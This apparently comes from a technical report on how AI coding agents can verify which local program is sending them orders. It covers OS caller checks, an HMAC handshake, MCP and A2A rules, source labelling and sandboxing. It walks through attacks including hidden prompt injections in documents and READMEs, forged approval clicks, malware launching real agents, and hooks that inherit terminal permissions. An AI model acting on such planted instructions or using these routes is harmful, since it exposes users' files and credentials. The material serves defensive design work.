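The requirement applies to messages a program receives, so it may not protect the first message the program sends. In *Outgoing XPC message goes through to untrusted Peer*, a developer tested the check by replacing a background service with a malicious version. The app reported that the signature was wrong, but the fake service had already received the app's message. An agent should send something harmless first and wait for a valid reply before it sends a token or a private file. Otherwise it could give away a secret, as Sticky Password's extension did.

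### Android

The separate user number that Android gives each app also identifies it to other apps. Apps communicate through Binder, a system built into the kernel. Binder attaches the caller's user number to each call, and the caller cannot change it. The receiving app can then use Android to look up which installed app has that number.

An app can also protect a function with a "signature" permission, which Android grants only to apps signed with the same key as the app that defined it. A company's email app could use this to accept requests from the company's own agent and refuse those from other companies' apps. Apps from different companies need another method, such as comparing the caller's signing certificate with a stored copy of the expected one.

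If Ana's converter were an Android app, it would have its own user number and could not call the agent under the editor's identity. But older apps signed with the same key could choose to share a number, and all sites open in a browser share the browser's number. An agent that accepts calls from the browser would therefore still need to check which site made each request.

### What each check can stop

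| Check | What it identifies | Who vouches for it | Which of the five attackers it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux socket permissions and peer credentials | User account | The kernel | Web pages and browser extensions |
| Linux process handle | One running process | The kernel | No others on its own, but it prevents confusion over reused numbers |
| Separate Linux socket for each app | Sandboxed app | The sandboxing software | Web pages, extensions, and other agents if they are sandboxed |
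| Windows pipe access list | User account or login session | Windows | Web pages and extensions |
| Windows integrity level | Level of privilege | Windows | Same-user processes and other agents, if the protected agent runs at a higher level |
| macOS code-signing requirement | Signed program | macOS, using the developer's certificate | Web pages, extensions, other agents and same-user processes, unless they act through an approved program |
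| Android user number | App | The kernel | Other apps, including agents |
| Android signature permission | Apps signed with one key | Android | Apps from other developers |

The Linux and Windows checks stop web pages and extensions mainly because browser code cannot open sockets or pipes by itself. An extension can still get through if the user has installed a helper program that forwards its messages.

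None of these checks reliably stops an administrator-level process. On Linux, for example, the kernel lets a program with enough privileges put another process's ID in the credentials it sends with a message. The program can also run under Ana's account if an access list requires that account.

On Ana's laptop, the macOS signature check offers the most protection against the converter, which cannot copy the editor's signature onto its own program. This protection depends on the editor running only code its developer intended. Developers of agents have often used tokens instead, as Anthropic did when it fixed Claude Code's editor extensions. A token works on every operating system, but the converter may be able to read it from disk.

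### Genuine programs that run other people's code

Many agents and MCP servers, like the fake Claude Code from npm, are scripts that run inside a general interpreter such as Node.js or Python, so a signature check identifies only the interpreter. If Ana's agent required a valid signature from its tool server, a script written by the converter's author would pass too. Checking the script's file name too would not help much, because the converter can edit the file or start the interpreter with misleading arguments.

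A developer can give the agent its own identity by packaging the script and interpreter as one signed program. The package must not load outside code merely because a setting or command specifies it, or the converter could run its own script under the agent's signature.

Plug-ins cause a similar problem. VS Code runs extensions from many developers in a shared process. If Ana's agent accepts connections from that process because Microsoft signed it, the agent also accepts messages from any extension running there, since the signature does not show which extension sent them.

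Malware can also inject code into a genuine program that is already running, and the code then has that program's identity. Some infostealers get around Chrome's App-Bound Encryption this way. Fitzl (2020), in *XPC exploitation on macOS*, warns that checking a client's signature is pointless if another program can inject code into the client. Fitzl found that developers often verified who had signed a client but not whether it used macOS's protections against injection.

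The main protections on macOS are the hardened runtime, which restricts interference with a running program, and library validation, which limits the code it can load. Some apps turn off part of this protection to use plug-ins. The OBTS talk recommends checking for both protections, along with the developer team, the app's name and its version. Without the version check, an attacker could run an old copy of the client that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Windows offers less protection between ordinary programs at the same integrity level, and on Linux the rules for changing another process's memory vary by distribution.

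An agent's child processes are harder to classify. When Ana's coding agent runs a test or installs a package, it starts another program, which usually inherits the agent's account and may inherit its open connections. A password manager that trusts everything the agent starts would also trust a malicious package the agent has just installed. Refusing all child processes would break legitimate tools, since agents start many of their MCP servers this way. The agent can at least close its private connections before it starts a command, so the new program does not inherit them.

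The engineer in the forum thread about audit tokens also pointed to a feature in Apple's macOS 27 beta that lets security software follow a process's descendants. The feature could help a security product connect a suspicious program to the agent that started it, but it would not show whether Ana had wanted the agent to run that program.

A program's identity also does not show who is directing it. In the Nx attack, malware started the victims' real coding agents and gave them a task. If the model's provider had been able to check the agent's signature, the check would have passed. The converter could likewise start Ana's real editor with a prepared project, and the editor might pass the project's instructions to the agent over a verified connection.

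### The screen and keyboard

Some agents take a screenshot, have a model choose where to click, and send the click to the operating system. Other programs can influence such an agent without connecting to it. The converter could draw a false message on Ana's screen for the agent to read, or type a request into the agent's window. Peer credentials do not protect against either attack, so the agent depends on how the system separates windows.

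Before Vista, any Windows program could control the windows of any other program on the same desktop. Vista introduced User Interface Privilege Isolation, which restricts this by integrity level. According to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, a program can send keystrokes and clicks only to programs at its own level or below. The converter therefore can't click inside a program running as administrator, but it can type into Ana's coding agent and press Enter. It could also click "Allow" in her browser agent's side panel. A browser normally treats a click sent through the operating system as genuine, so the isTrusted check that Manifold recommended for Claude in Chrome would not detect it.

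Windows programs also share the screen and the clipboard, whatever their privileges. Microsoft acknowledges that a program with fewer rights can paint over the window of a program with more. Suppose Ana runs a screen-reading agent as an administrator so that it can change system settings. The converter could not send clicks to the settings window, but it could cover part of it with a false label so that the agent clicks in the wrong place.

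Screen readers and other accessibility tools need to work with every window, so Windows allows them an exception called UI Access. To qualify, a program must declare that it needs the exception, have a signature that the computer trusts and be stored in a folder that only administrators can change. Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding software flaws, found nine ways around Administrator Protection, a new Windows feature meant to separate administrator programs more strictly from the user's other programs. Five of the nine were related to UI Access, and Microsoft has fixed them all. An agent that controls the whole desktop might need the same exception, and a flaw in the agent could then affect administrator programs too.

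On Linux, the protection depends heavily on the display system. Under X11, the older system, a program connected to Ana's screen can generally read other windows, record her typing and send false keystrokes. Under Wayland, the program that manages the desktop sends keystrokes only to the window in use and normally prevents programs from reading each other's windows. A program usually needs the user's permission to take a screenshot or control the mouse. However, some Wayland desktops give ordinary programs more direct access, and older X11 programs running on a Wayland desktop can often still watch one another.

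macOS asks the user to approve screen recording, keystroke monitoring and control of other apps separately for each program. These permissions can cover more than the user expects when an agent runs in a terminal, because macOS may treat the terminal app as responsible for the agent's actions. If Ana lets her terminal control other apps so that her agent can click buttons, a malicious package that she later runs in the terminal may get the same permission. Android has a similar permission for accessibility services, which can read other apps' screens and tap their buttons once the user has turned them on.

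An agent that reads the screen and clicks needs these permissions, so stricter rules for other programs do not make the agent itself harmless. If a web page hijacks an agent that can control the desktop, the agent could click an approval in another program on the attacker's behalf. That program would receive the click from software that Ana had allowed to use the mouse.

The agent's software can reduce some of these risks by querying the operating system for the program that owns the window the model is about to click. The software can stop if that program is not the expected one or has changed since the screenshot. In a browser, this check would confirm only that the window belonged to the browser, so the agent would also need to check the page's address. These checks would not detect a false label that came from the right program, such as one that a website's owner had put on the page.

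## How should an agent check who is giving it orders?

Suppose a message reaches Ana's coding agent over its connection to the editor, asking the agent to run a script that updates a client's website. The operating system may be able to confirm that the editor is at the other end. The agent's software still needs answers to three questions before it acts:

- Authentication: who sent this message?
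- Authorisation: may that sender ask for this action?
- Authorship: did the sender write the instruction, or is it passing on someone else's text?

Authenticating a caller, limiting what the caller can do, and deciding whether to obey instructions in the content it sends are separate checks, and a developer can get one right and another wrong. MCP Inspector had no authentication, so a website could send it commands. OpenClaw's gateway did authenticate callers, but a web page that guessed the password got an administrator's powers. Cline's report-sorting agent had good reason to accept reports from strangers, but it mistakenly obeyed instructions inside one of them.

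### Which check do developers get wrong most often?

Zhang and colleagues at the University at Buffalo gathered all 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and recovered the faulty code for 446 of them. They give no total for missing caller checks, but each advisory has a label from a standard list of software weaknesses, and several of those labels concern permissions.

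| Kind of fault | Advisories |
|---|---|
| No authentication where the software needed it | 10 |
| A caller could fake an identity | 6 |
| Other faulty authentication | 5 |
| A caller could get around an authorisation check | 77 |
| Faulty access control | 21 |
| No authorisation check (two similar labels) | 28 |
| A caller could reach someone else's data by changing an identifier | 10 |
| Total | 157 |

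The total, about 35% of the 446 advisories, is rough because some advisories may have two of these labels and some access-control faults may not involve a caller. The difference between the two kinds of check is clearer, with 136 labels for authorisation faults and 21 for authentication faults. OpenClaw's developers were much more likely to make a mistake about what a caller could do than about who the caller was. Researchers have examined OpenClaw unusually closely, so the pattern may differ in other agents.

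Zhang and colleagues also tested whether automatic scanners could find OpenClaw's flaws. They used Semgrep, which looks for patterns in code, and CodeQL, which can also follow calls from one function to another. They wrote 47 new rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL based on the 229 advisories published before April, then tried them on the 217 later ones. Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% with its standard rules to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%.

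These detection rates are probably too high. The researchers counted a flaw as detected if the scanner raised any alarm in a file that the developers later changed to fix it, and rules that raise many alarms will sometimes flag the right file by chance. On OpenClaw's full code in June 2026, the two scanners raised 7,229 alarms. One reviewer checked a sample of 50 and found 6 (12%) correct. At that rate, a developer using these rules would have to dismiss about seven false alarms for each correct one.

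Missing authorisation is hard for a scanner to recognise because a function that returns a file without checking the caller can look the same as one that is supposed to be public. Even with the new rules, Semgrep detected only five of the ten flaws in which a caller could reach someone else's data, and CodeQL detected six. Developers can reduce the problem by sending every request through a single check that refuses anything without a rule allowing it. If they forget a rule, a legitimate request fails and somebody notices.

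### A handshake between the agent and the editor

Standard cryptography can handle the authentication, but the details depend on which program starts the other. If the editor starts the agent, they need no password because they can use a private channel, as an agent and its tool server often do.

But Ana often opens her agent in a separate terminal window, and then the two programs need a way to locate each other. The agent can generate a random 256-bit key each time it starts and write the key and the address where it is listening to a file that only Ana's account can read. If other programs also connect to the agent, each should have its own key, so that the agent can tell them apart without relying on the names they give.

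To avoid giving the key to a fake agent, each program can prove that it has the key by calculating a code:

proof = HMAC(key, role + editor's challenge + agent's challenge + channel)

HMAC is a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can calculate the right code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. A challenge is a random number that a program generates for one connection. The handshake has five steps:

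1. The editor reads the key from the file, connects to the agent and sends a challenge.
2. The agent generates its own challenge. It sends this to the editor with a proof in which the role is "agent".
3. The editor calculates the same code. If the codes differ, it disconnects and warns Ana.
4. If they match, the editor sends back a proof in which the role is "editor".
5. The agent checks that proof and opens a session.

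The fresh challenges prevent replay, because a proof recorded from an earlier connection will not match the new numbers. If the proof did not include the role, an attacker could connect to the agent, receive its proof and send it back as the editor's.

The channel is the network address and port, or the path of the socket. Including it in the codes guards against a fake server that takes the expected port and relays messages to the real agent on another. The codes then don't match, because the editor's code includes the port it connected to and the agent's includes the port it is listening on. The address matters too, because one program can listen on 127.0.0.1 while another uses the same port number on ::1.

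The key must be random, not a password someone chose. The agent sends a proof to anyone who connects, so an attacker could save a proof and test password guesses against it on another computer, with no limit on attempts. The agent can also check the client's peer credentials or signature before it answers, if the system supports it.

### Limiting the session

The handshake shows that the client has the editor's key. The agent should then accept only the actions on the editor's list, such as reporting which files are open, sending the text Ana has selected and displaying a proposed change. The list should not include changing the agent's settings or adding a standing approval. The agent's ordinary software has to enforce the list, since text that a model reads might lead it to ignore the list.

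This works well for an editor that only supplies information. But many editors also have a chat panel where the user types tasks for the agent, so they need permission to submit tasks. A program with the editor's key could then use ordinary language to request almost anything. The software can still limit what these tasks do, for example by letting them read project files but requiring Ana's approval before they run a command or send anything over the internet.

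### Approving one exact action

Suppose the agent now wants to run the script that updates the client's website. Its software can create a record of the proposed action, listing the full command, the folder, the destination server, the session and a fingerprint of the script (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file). The record also has a random number and an expiry time, perhaps two minutes away. Ana sees the command and destination in the agent's own window and approves them. Just before running the script, the software checks that the details still match the record, then deletes the record so that nobody can reuse the approval.

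A general "yes" was enough when LayerX forged approvals in Claude in Chrome, but it would not be enough here. If another program rewrote the script after Ana clicked "Approve", the command would look the same but the fingerprint would differ.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* applies similar rules to logins through a web browser. The value that links a user's consent to a login request must work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes. A cookie that records consent must name the client the user approved, not just that the user agreed. Programs that install a local tool server with one click must show the exact command in full in a consent window.

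Even with an exact approval, Ana cannot tell whether the action is safe. The script might download more code when it runs, which the fingerprint would not cover. She may also tire of the prompts and stop reading them. A limited standing approval could help, such as permission to run one project's tests for the next hour while the test command and its files stay the same. But a coding agent's job is to edit those files, so the developer would have to leave some of them out of the fingerprint.

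### Testing the design against the five attackers

| Attacker | What the design prevents | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | It cannot read the key, so it cannot open a session | Show the agent text that contains instructions |
| Browser extension | It cannot read the key unless a helper program supplies it | Alter pages the agent reads, or click "Approve" if the prompt appears in a web page |
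| Another agent | It cannot connect if its sandbox hides the key file | Read the key if it has no such sandbox, or leave instructions in a shared file |
| Same-user process | It cannot reuse an old proof or approval | Read the key file, start its own copy of the agent, or type an approval into the agent's window |
| Administrator-level process | Nothing reliable | Read keys from memory or replace the agent's software |

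The design protects best against web pages and programs running under another user's account. It fails against Ana's file converter, because the converter can read the key and complete the handshake. A private channel removes the need for the key file, but the converter can still start a new agent with its own private channel.

### What MCP requires

Several standards cover communication between agents and other programs, but only MCP covers two programs on the same machine in much detail. Its documents use "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations, which developers may ignore if they have a good reason.

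An agent can connect to a tool server in two standard ways: stdio (standard input and output) or HTTP, the web's protocol. With stdio, the agent starts the server and exchanges messages with it through a private channel. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) explains that authentication is then implicit, much as it usually is when a user passes a request directly to a command-line program. The security guidance recommends stdio for local servers. A developer who uses HTTP should require a token or use a restricted local channel such as a Unix socket.

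Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server to check the Origin header and refuse a request if the header is present and invalid. It recommends that a server authenticate every connection and, when running locally, listen only on the loopback address. Only the Origin check is mandatory, and it concerns web pages. A local server could meet that requirement and still accept orders from Ana's converter, which can leave the header out.

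MCP also has an authorisation system based on OAuth, but the Model Context Protocol specification makes it optional, and it covers only HTTP connections. Servers that use stdio should instead get credentials from their environment variables, the kind of setting that the Nx malware copied. Servers that use the OAuth system must reject tokens issued for a different server, so a token for Ana's calendar would not work on her client's hosting server. They must also not forward the tokens they receive to other services.

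MCP servers can give out a handle, such as a shopping cart number, so that a client can return to its earlier work. The security guidance forbids treating possession of a handle as authentication, and suggests storing each handle with its user's ID. This guidance loses much of its value on a personal computer like Ana's, where the editor, agent and converter all run as the same user. A local server would have to record which program received the handle, and would need a reliable way to identify that program.

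The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions and the opening exchange between client and server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now includes the client's name and version, but the client supplies both itself. The converter could give the editor's name, just as a web page could tell OpenClaw's gateway that it was a command-line program. Developers who want the handshake described above can run it before the first MCP message, since the protocol allows custom connection methods.

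The July version also lets a server pause a task and ask the user for confirmation. The client then repeats the original request with the user's answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this before running a query that would delete data. Keeping the answer with the request makes it easier to approve one exact action. But the answer reaches the server through the client, so a hostile client could invent it.

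### Standards for agents on different computers

Google proposed the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists spoofed agents among the risks of this kind of cooperation. Each A2A agent publishes an "agent card", a file with its address, abilities and accepted login methods.

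AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a tool that developers use to build agents, points out that a client must fetch an agent's card before it has any reason to trust the card. Someone who substitutes a false card can send the client to a different server or remove the requirement to log in. A2A therefore lets an agent sign its card. The agent first puts the card's contents in a standard order with standard spacing, so that the same information always produces the same bytes, then signs the result. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature names a key and the web address where the client can find it.

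A valid signature alone doesn't prove that a card is genuine, because an attacker can sign a false card with their own key and give their own web address for that key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the client needs a list of signers it trusts and a way to learn that a key is no longer valid. Signing is also optional. Clients should check a signature if there is one, but an attacker could avoid the check by publishing an unsigned card if the client accepts unsigned cards.

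The rules for requests are stricter. According to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, servers must authenticate every incoming request and use HTTPS in production. Two programs on Ana's laptop could follow these rules, but HTTPS usually depends on certificates for public domain names, and programs on the loopback address don't have such names. A signed card would also do little to distinguish the editor from the converter. The signature shows who published the agent's description, but the converter can copy the signed file.

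General work on agent identity is at an earlier stage and focuses on organisations. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would begin with agents inside businesses and government agencies, where the organisation has more control, and might cover individuals' agents later. They ask how to link an agent's actions to the person who approved them, and how an agent can prove its authority to take a particular action.

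Most of the standards that Booth and colleagues list already exist, including OAuth and MCP. SPIFFE, which gives a running program a cryptographic identity, is the closest fit for the local problem. With a laptop version, someone would still have to decide which programs deserve an identity. Companies normally have an administrator to do this, but Ana does not.

The proposal attracted more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST is taking further comments on a rolling basis, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) The centre has published a summary of the responses but no standard. In a post based on the responses, NIST wrote that many of the difficulties have affected identity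 systems for decades.

The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has also concentrated on organisations that deploy agents, according to its *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025). The whitepaper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), describes what developers can use now and what they will need as agents become more independent. *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* reports that in March 2026 a group at the foundation turned that analysis into recommendations for the US government. Neither this work nor NIST's appears to include a handshake between two programs on a personal computer.

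### Why a verified sender can still pass on an attack

Suppose Ana selects a page of a client's document in her editor and asks the agent to summarise it. Someone has hidden an instruction in the page to upload her project files. The editor completes the handshake, and its session allows it to send selected text. The agent correctly identifies the editor as the sender and is right to accept the message, but the message includes an instruction written by a stranger.

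Better authentication would not help, because the editor is genuine and is doing what Ana asked. In the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, one agent likewise forwarded a malicious command it had read in a document. A signature on the message would have correctly shown that that agent sent it.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 80 papers on agent security, traces the problem to an old assumption. Security systems often check a program once and then trust it to keep behaving as its developer intended. But an agent's behaviour can change with what it has just read, even when its permissions stay the same. An agent with permission to read email might use it to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links.

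They also offer a proof that no program can check every possible agent in advance and always decide correctly whether it will break a rule. An agent could run some other program and delete all the user's files if, and only if, that program eventually stops. A perfect checker would have to determine whether the program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this for every program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

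Shi and colleagues prove that no checker can be right about every agent. Their conclusion that fixed permissions cannot control agents goes further than the proof, because a cautious system could still block harmful actions along with some harmless ones. If Ana's agent has no tool that can delete files outside one folder, and the operating system enforces that limit, the agent cannot delete her other files, whatever it reads. Fixed permissions do fail when the harmful action is one the agent needs for ordinary work, such as sending an email.

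Their alternative is to adjust permissions as the agent works. The software would estimate how far it can trust the agent's information and its plan, multiply the two numbers, and divide the result by the risk of the proposed action:

safety margin = (trust in information × trust in plan) ÷ risk

The software allows an action if the margin is high, asks the user to approve it if the margin is middling, and blocks it if the margin is low. Suppose the two trust values are 0.9 and 0.8 and the risk is 0.4. The margin is 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1.8, which might be enough for the agent to go ahead. If the agent then reads a stranger's web page and trust in its information falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the margin drops to 0.6 and the software blocks the same action.

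The numbers in this example are invented, and choosing real ones is the main difficulty. A developer can rank actions by risk fairly easily, since deleting a folder is plainly worse than reading a file, but has no comparable way to measure how much a hidden instruction has influenced a plan. The formula is most useful as a reminder that reading untrusted text should reduce what the agent can do next without asking.

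### Labelling text by its source

To apply such a rule, the agent's software needs a record of where each piece of text came from. Shi and colleagues propose labelling text when it enters the system and adding an integrity tag, a code that shows whether anyone has since changed the text. The software would then track which text influenced a plan, check the plan against the agent's permissions and record each step. Booth and colleagues also want NIST's project to track the origins of prompts and data, so that an organisation can consider them when deciding what an agent may do.

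For Ana's agent, the labels might be "typed by Ana", "selected in the editor" and "downloaded from the web". The program that receives the text must assign the label, because the text itself can contain false claims about its origin. A wrong label can mislead even a careful model, as happened with the mislabelled group-chat messages in the *LivePI* tests.

Outside text can also reach the model by routes that developers overlook. Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in which OpenClaw put the name of the project folder directly into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model normally treats as most trustworthy. Whoever named the folder could therefore add to those instructions. In another flaw, part of an incoming web request went into a log that the model later read. In both cases, the software presented the outside text as its own.

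Labeling the model's answer is harder than labeling its input, because the answer may depend on everything in the prompt. The safe rule is to give the answer the label of the least trusted text the model has read. If Ana's agent reads one web page, everything it writes afterwards in that conversation counts as untrusted, including its plans. The software would have to ask her about almost every important action, and she might start approving them without thinking.

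A developer can limit the harm from hidden instructions by having a separate model, with no access to tools, read the untrusted text. That model returns only a fixed kind of answer, such as a date or a price, and the main model never sees the original text. A hidden instruction could still cause a wrong price, but it could not pass the main model a command to upload files. The method suits simple questions about a document but is much less useful for programming, where the agent needs to read the code itself.

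Developers have also tried to follow untrusted data through an agent's source code, with mixed results. CodeQL has standard queries that trace outside data to the places where it could do damage. When Zhang and colleagues ran its 104 security queries on OpenClaw's 16,433 code files, 21 queries failed to finish within their four-hour limits, including the one for malicious commands. Their own simpler queries finished within minutes, but mostly looked for missing checks near a risky operation and did not follow the data all the way. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing new agent-specific queries that treat documents, tool results and stored memory as possible sources of hostile text.

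The agent also has to keep labels attached when it saves text. If it copies a sentence from a web page into its memory file without the label, the sentence will later look like one of the agent's own notes. An integrity tag would let the agent detect that another program had edited the note or its label, provided that program could not read the key used to make the tag.

Even with a perfect label showing who wrote an instruction, the agent still has to decide whether to follow it, because users often want it to follow someone else's instructions. Ana might ask the agent to set up a client's project by following the README, a file in which the project's developers explain how to install it. Her request reasonably covers installing the listed packages inside the project folder, but not sending her login files to a website. If the README includes a command to do that, the software should stop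 and ask her before running it.

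## If malware already runs as the user, can anything protect the agent?

Ana's file converter runs under her account, so it can read her agent's key, edit the agent's settings and often type into its window. Many software makers conclude that a program cannot defend itself against malware running as the user, which is mostly true of checks inside the agent. Running the agent outside Ana's account can protect its logins and settings, but the converter may still be able to send it orders in her name.

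### The argument that local malware is out of scope

Suppose a developer makes Ana's coding agent ask for a PIN before it runs a command. The converter might record the PIN as she types it, or edit the file that controls the feature to turn it off. If the agent's program is in her home folder, the converter can also replace the program with a copy that never asks for a PIN.

Any further check has the same weakness, because the converter can change its code and data. It gives Ana another prompt to answer, but the malware's author only has to write a workaround once. The converter can also open most of her files without the agent, so even a perfect check would leave much of her data exposed.

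Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and several other browsers, has made this argument its policy. Its *Security FAQ* says that "physically-local attacks", which include attacks by malicious software running outside the browser, do not count as security bugs. If the converter loads a hostile extension into Ana's browser, Chromium does not consider that a flaw in the browser. The Edge team takes a similar view. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* lists changing the browser's program file and injecting code into its running processes among the attacks that earn researchers no reward.

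Agent makers have taken the same position. Anthropic closed Silverfort's report about Claude Code's Keychain login as out of scope, and OpenClaw tells users to treat disk access as the trust boundary.

These policies determine which reports a company will handle as security bugs. They do not show that every local defence is useless, and Google built App-Bound Encryption to hinder the kind of malware that Chromium's policy excludes. The policies also concern what a single application can do. Chromium's *Side Channel Threat Model*, which covers attacks that read another program's memory, makes the hardware and the operating system responsible for separating programs. It says that if they fail, "there's nothing an application (like a web browser) can do".

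### Permissions the malware may lack

The sceptical argument assumes that the converter can already do everything the agent can. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* makes an exception where that is false. The project may accept a report if an attacker can use part of Chrome, such as its updater, to gain rights on the machine that the attacker did not have (local privilege escalation). By the same reasoning, an agent with more access than the converter should check who is giving it instructions, even if both run under Ana's account.

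The most common example is on Macs, where a coding agent that Ana starts in a terminal can inherit the permissions she has given the terminal. Some developers get tired of the prompts and give their terminal Full Disk Access, which covers mail, messages and other protected data.

The converter has none of these permissions when Ana opens it from its own icon. But if it adds a session-start hook to the agent's settings, the agent runs the converter's command the next time it starts in Ana's terminal. That command may then have Full Disk Access too. Ana sees no new prompt, because macOS attributes the access to her terminal.

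Ana can remove most of this extra access by turning off Full Disk Access for her terminal. A developer could also package the agent as a separate app, so that Ana could grant it permissions without granting them to every other command she runs.

Administrator rights create a similar risk on any desktop system. If Ana runs her agent as an administrator but it reads settings from her ordinary home folder, the converter can add a command there and the agent will run it with administrator rights. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) requires agents to have no more rights than the user who starts them. That rule would prevent this attack if Ana had no administrator rights. It would not solve the Mac problem, because there the converter has fewer permissions than Ana.

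Remote accounts are a weaker exception, since malware can often copy the agent's tokens. It needs the agent, or at least the laptop, when a token is bound to the device or when an employer's server accepts connections only from that computer. In the Nx attack, installed agents added little to what the malware's ordinary code had already found, but most of the useful tokens there were easy to copy. As developers protect tokens better, attackers will have more reason to use the agent itself.

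### Hiding behind normal activity

Security software often looks for programs that behave unusually. A file converter that opens server keys and a browser's cookie database may trigger an alert. A coding agent routinely opens hundreds of files, runs commands and sends text over the internet, so it could attract less attention if it opened the same files.

This is plausible, but there appears to be no published comparison of how often security products catch the two. The converter also has to reach the agent first. A monitor could flag an unfamiliar program that starts a coding agent with its prompts turned off, because that is unusual behaviour.

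Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tags for the processes an agent starts and the tokens it uses, which would help an investigator tell the agent's actions from Ana's. The tags do not show who gave the agent a task, so anything it did on the converter's orders would have the same tag as work Ana requested. To tell the two apart, a company would also need the log to record which program submitted each task, and would need to keep a copy where the converter could not edit it.

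### Attackers that are not on the user's account

The argument about local malware does not apply to a web page or an ordinary extension, because neither can read the agent's files or replace its program. Chromium makes the same distinction, and may count it as a bug if an attacker can add a hostile extension without direct access to the user's profile.

A check that doesn't stop the converter can therefore still be necessary. Anthropic added a token to Claude Code's editor extensions, and although the converter can read the file that holds it, the token stopped websites from reading programmers' files. A company that receives a report about a "local" attack has to find out whether the attacker needs a program on the machine or only a page in the user's browser. OpenClaw's gateway treated the two alike when it relaxed its limit on password attempts for every loopback connection.

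### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

Some defences make theft harder but not impossible. Their value depends partly on whether the attacker must do the extra work once or for every victim. For illustration, if a criminal spends $20,000 on a way around a new form of encryption and uses it on 10,000 laptops, the defence adds only $2 to the cost of each theft. App-Bound Encryption has this weakness because a stealer's developer can write one workaround and supply it to every customer.

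A defence that requires a fresh action from each victim is harder to defeat on many machines at once. If Ana's agent needs her fingerprint whenever it uses its key, the converter has to stay on her laptop and wait for her to touch the sensor. Its operator would need every other infected machine's user to do the same.

How much a protection inconveniences the user also matters. Moving a login from a plaintext file into the system's credential store takes Ana almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if some stealers can get past it. A fingerprint request before every command would interrupt her all day, and she would probably turn it off.

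### Protecting the agent from the machine

A stronger approach is to stop running the agent under Ana's user account. Developers offer many sandboxes for agents, but most only protect the computer from the agent, and Ana also needs to protect the agent from other programs on the computer.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October 2026 post on Microsoft's Windows blog, describes a coding agent that is updating a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the server's configuration, but Windows blocks edits to that configuration, whatever the model outputs. This would protect a client's server from a mistake by Ana's agent, but it would not stop the converter from reading the agent's login or typing a request into its window.

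In one setup that Microsoft describes, the agent runs in the user's session and only its tool calls and generated code run inside containers. The converter could then still reach the agent's history and settings. Because it runs as Ana, it might also be able to get around the agent's policy by starting another copy of the agent with looser limits.

The choice of sandbox matters less than which account controls it.

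| Where the agent runs | What this keeps from the converter | What the converter can still do | What the agent still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox under Ana's account | Usually very little | Read the agent's files, change its settings and type into its window | The project folder and approved websites |
| Separate account with its own session | The agent's files, memory and desktop | Change shared files and send orders as Ana | Shared folders and its own logins |
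| Container that Ana's account controls | Usually very little | Open the container or start an altered copy | The project folder and network access |
| Virtual machine that Ana's account controls | Direct access to the agent's processes | Copy or alter the machine's disk file, or type into its window | A copy of the project and its own logins |
| Remote machine | The agent's files and memory, even from an administrator on Ana's laptop | Steal the login Ana uses to connect, or type into the connection | A copy of the project, its own logins and an internet connection |

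A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so it is usually the strongest local way to contain a dangerous agent. But it may protect an agent less well than a separate account does, because its disk is often an ordinary file in the user's home folder. The converter could copy that file and search it for tokens, or change it while the virtual machine is off. Ana could encrypt the disk or run the virtual machine under a different account.

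If the agent had a separate account, the operating system would stop the converter from opening the agent's login file, just as it would stop another person using the laptop. For the same reason, the converter couldn't add hooks to the agent's settings, unless the agent also loaded settings from a shared project.

The separation makes the agent less convenient. It can no longer use Ana's browser sessions, so she has to give it separate logins or limited tokens. She also has to choose which files to share, and the converter can still plant instructions in any folder that both accounts can write to. If she exchanges work with the agent through a code repository instead, she can review each change before the agent receives it.

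### Agent accounts on Windows

Microsoft has started to build separate accounts for agents into Windows. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced an agent account (a standard account without administrator rights) and an agent workspace, where the agent has its own desktop. Microsoft says the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries, and that it will handle breaches of them under its usual rules for fixing flaws. This commitment matters because browser makers, by contrast, can dismiss attacks by a process running as the same user.

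The feature was still in preview in December 2025 and was off by default. An administrator had to turn it on, and this enabled it for everyone who used the computer. According to Microsoft, an agent could request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In newer preview builds, the user could allow each agent to open these folders always, never or only after asking. The agent could also use any app installed for all users. It had its own session, so Windows sometimes warned people at shutdown that someone else was still using the PC.

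One of Microsoft's principles is that no other account on the system, even an administrator's, should have special access to an agent, except that of the owner it acts for. But Ana is the owner, and the converter runs as Ana. How much the exception weakens the protection depends on what Windows lets the owner's ordinary programs do, which the published principles do not specify.

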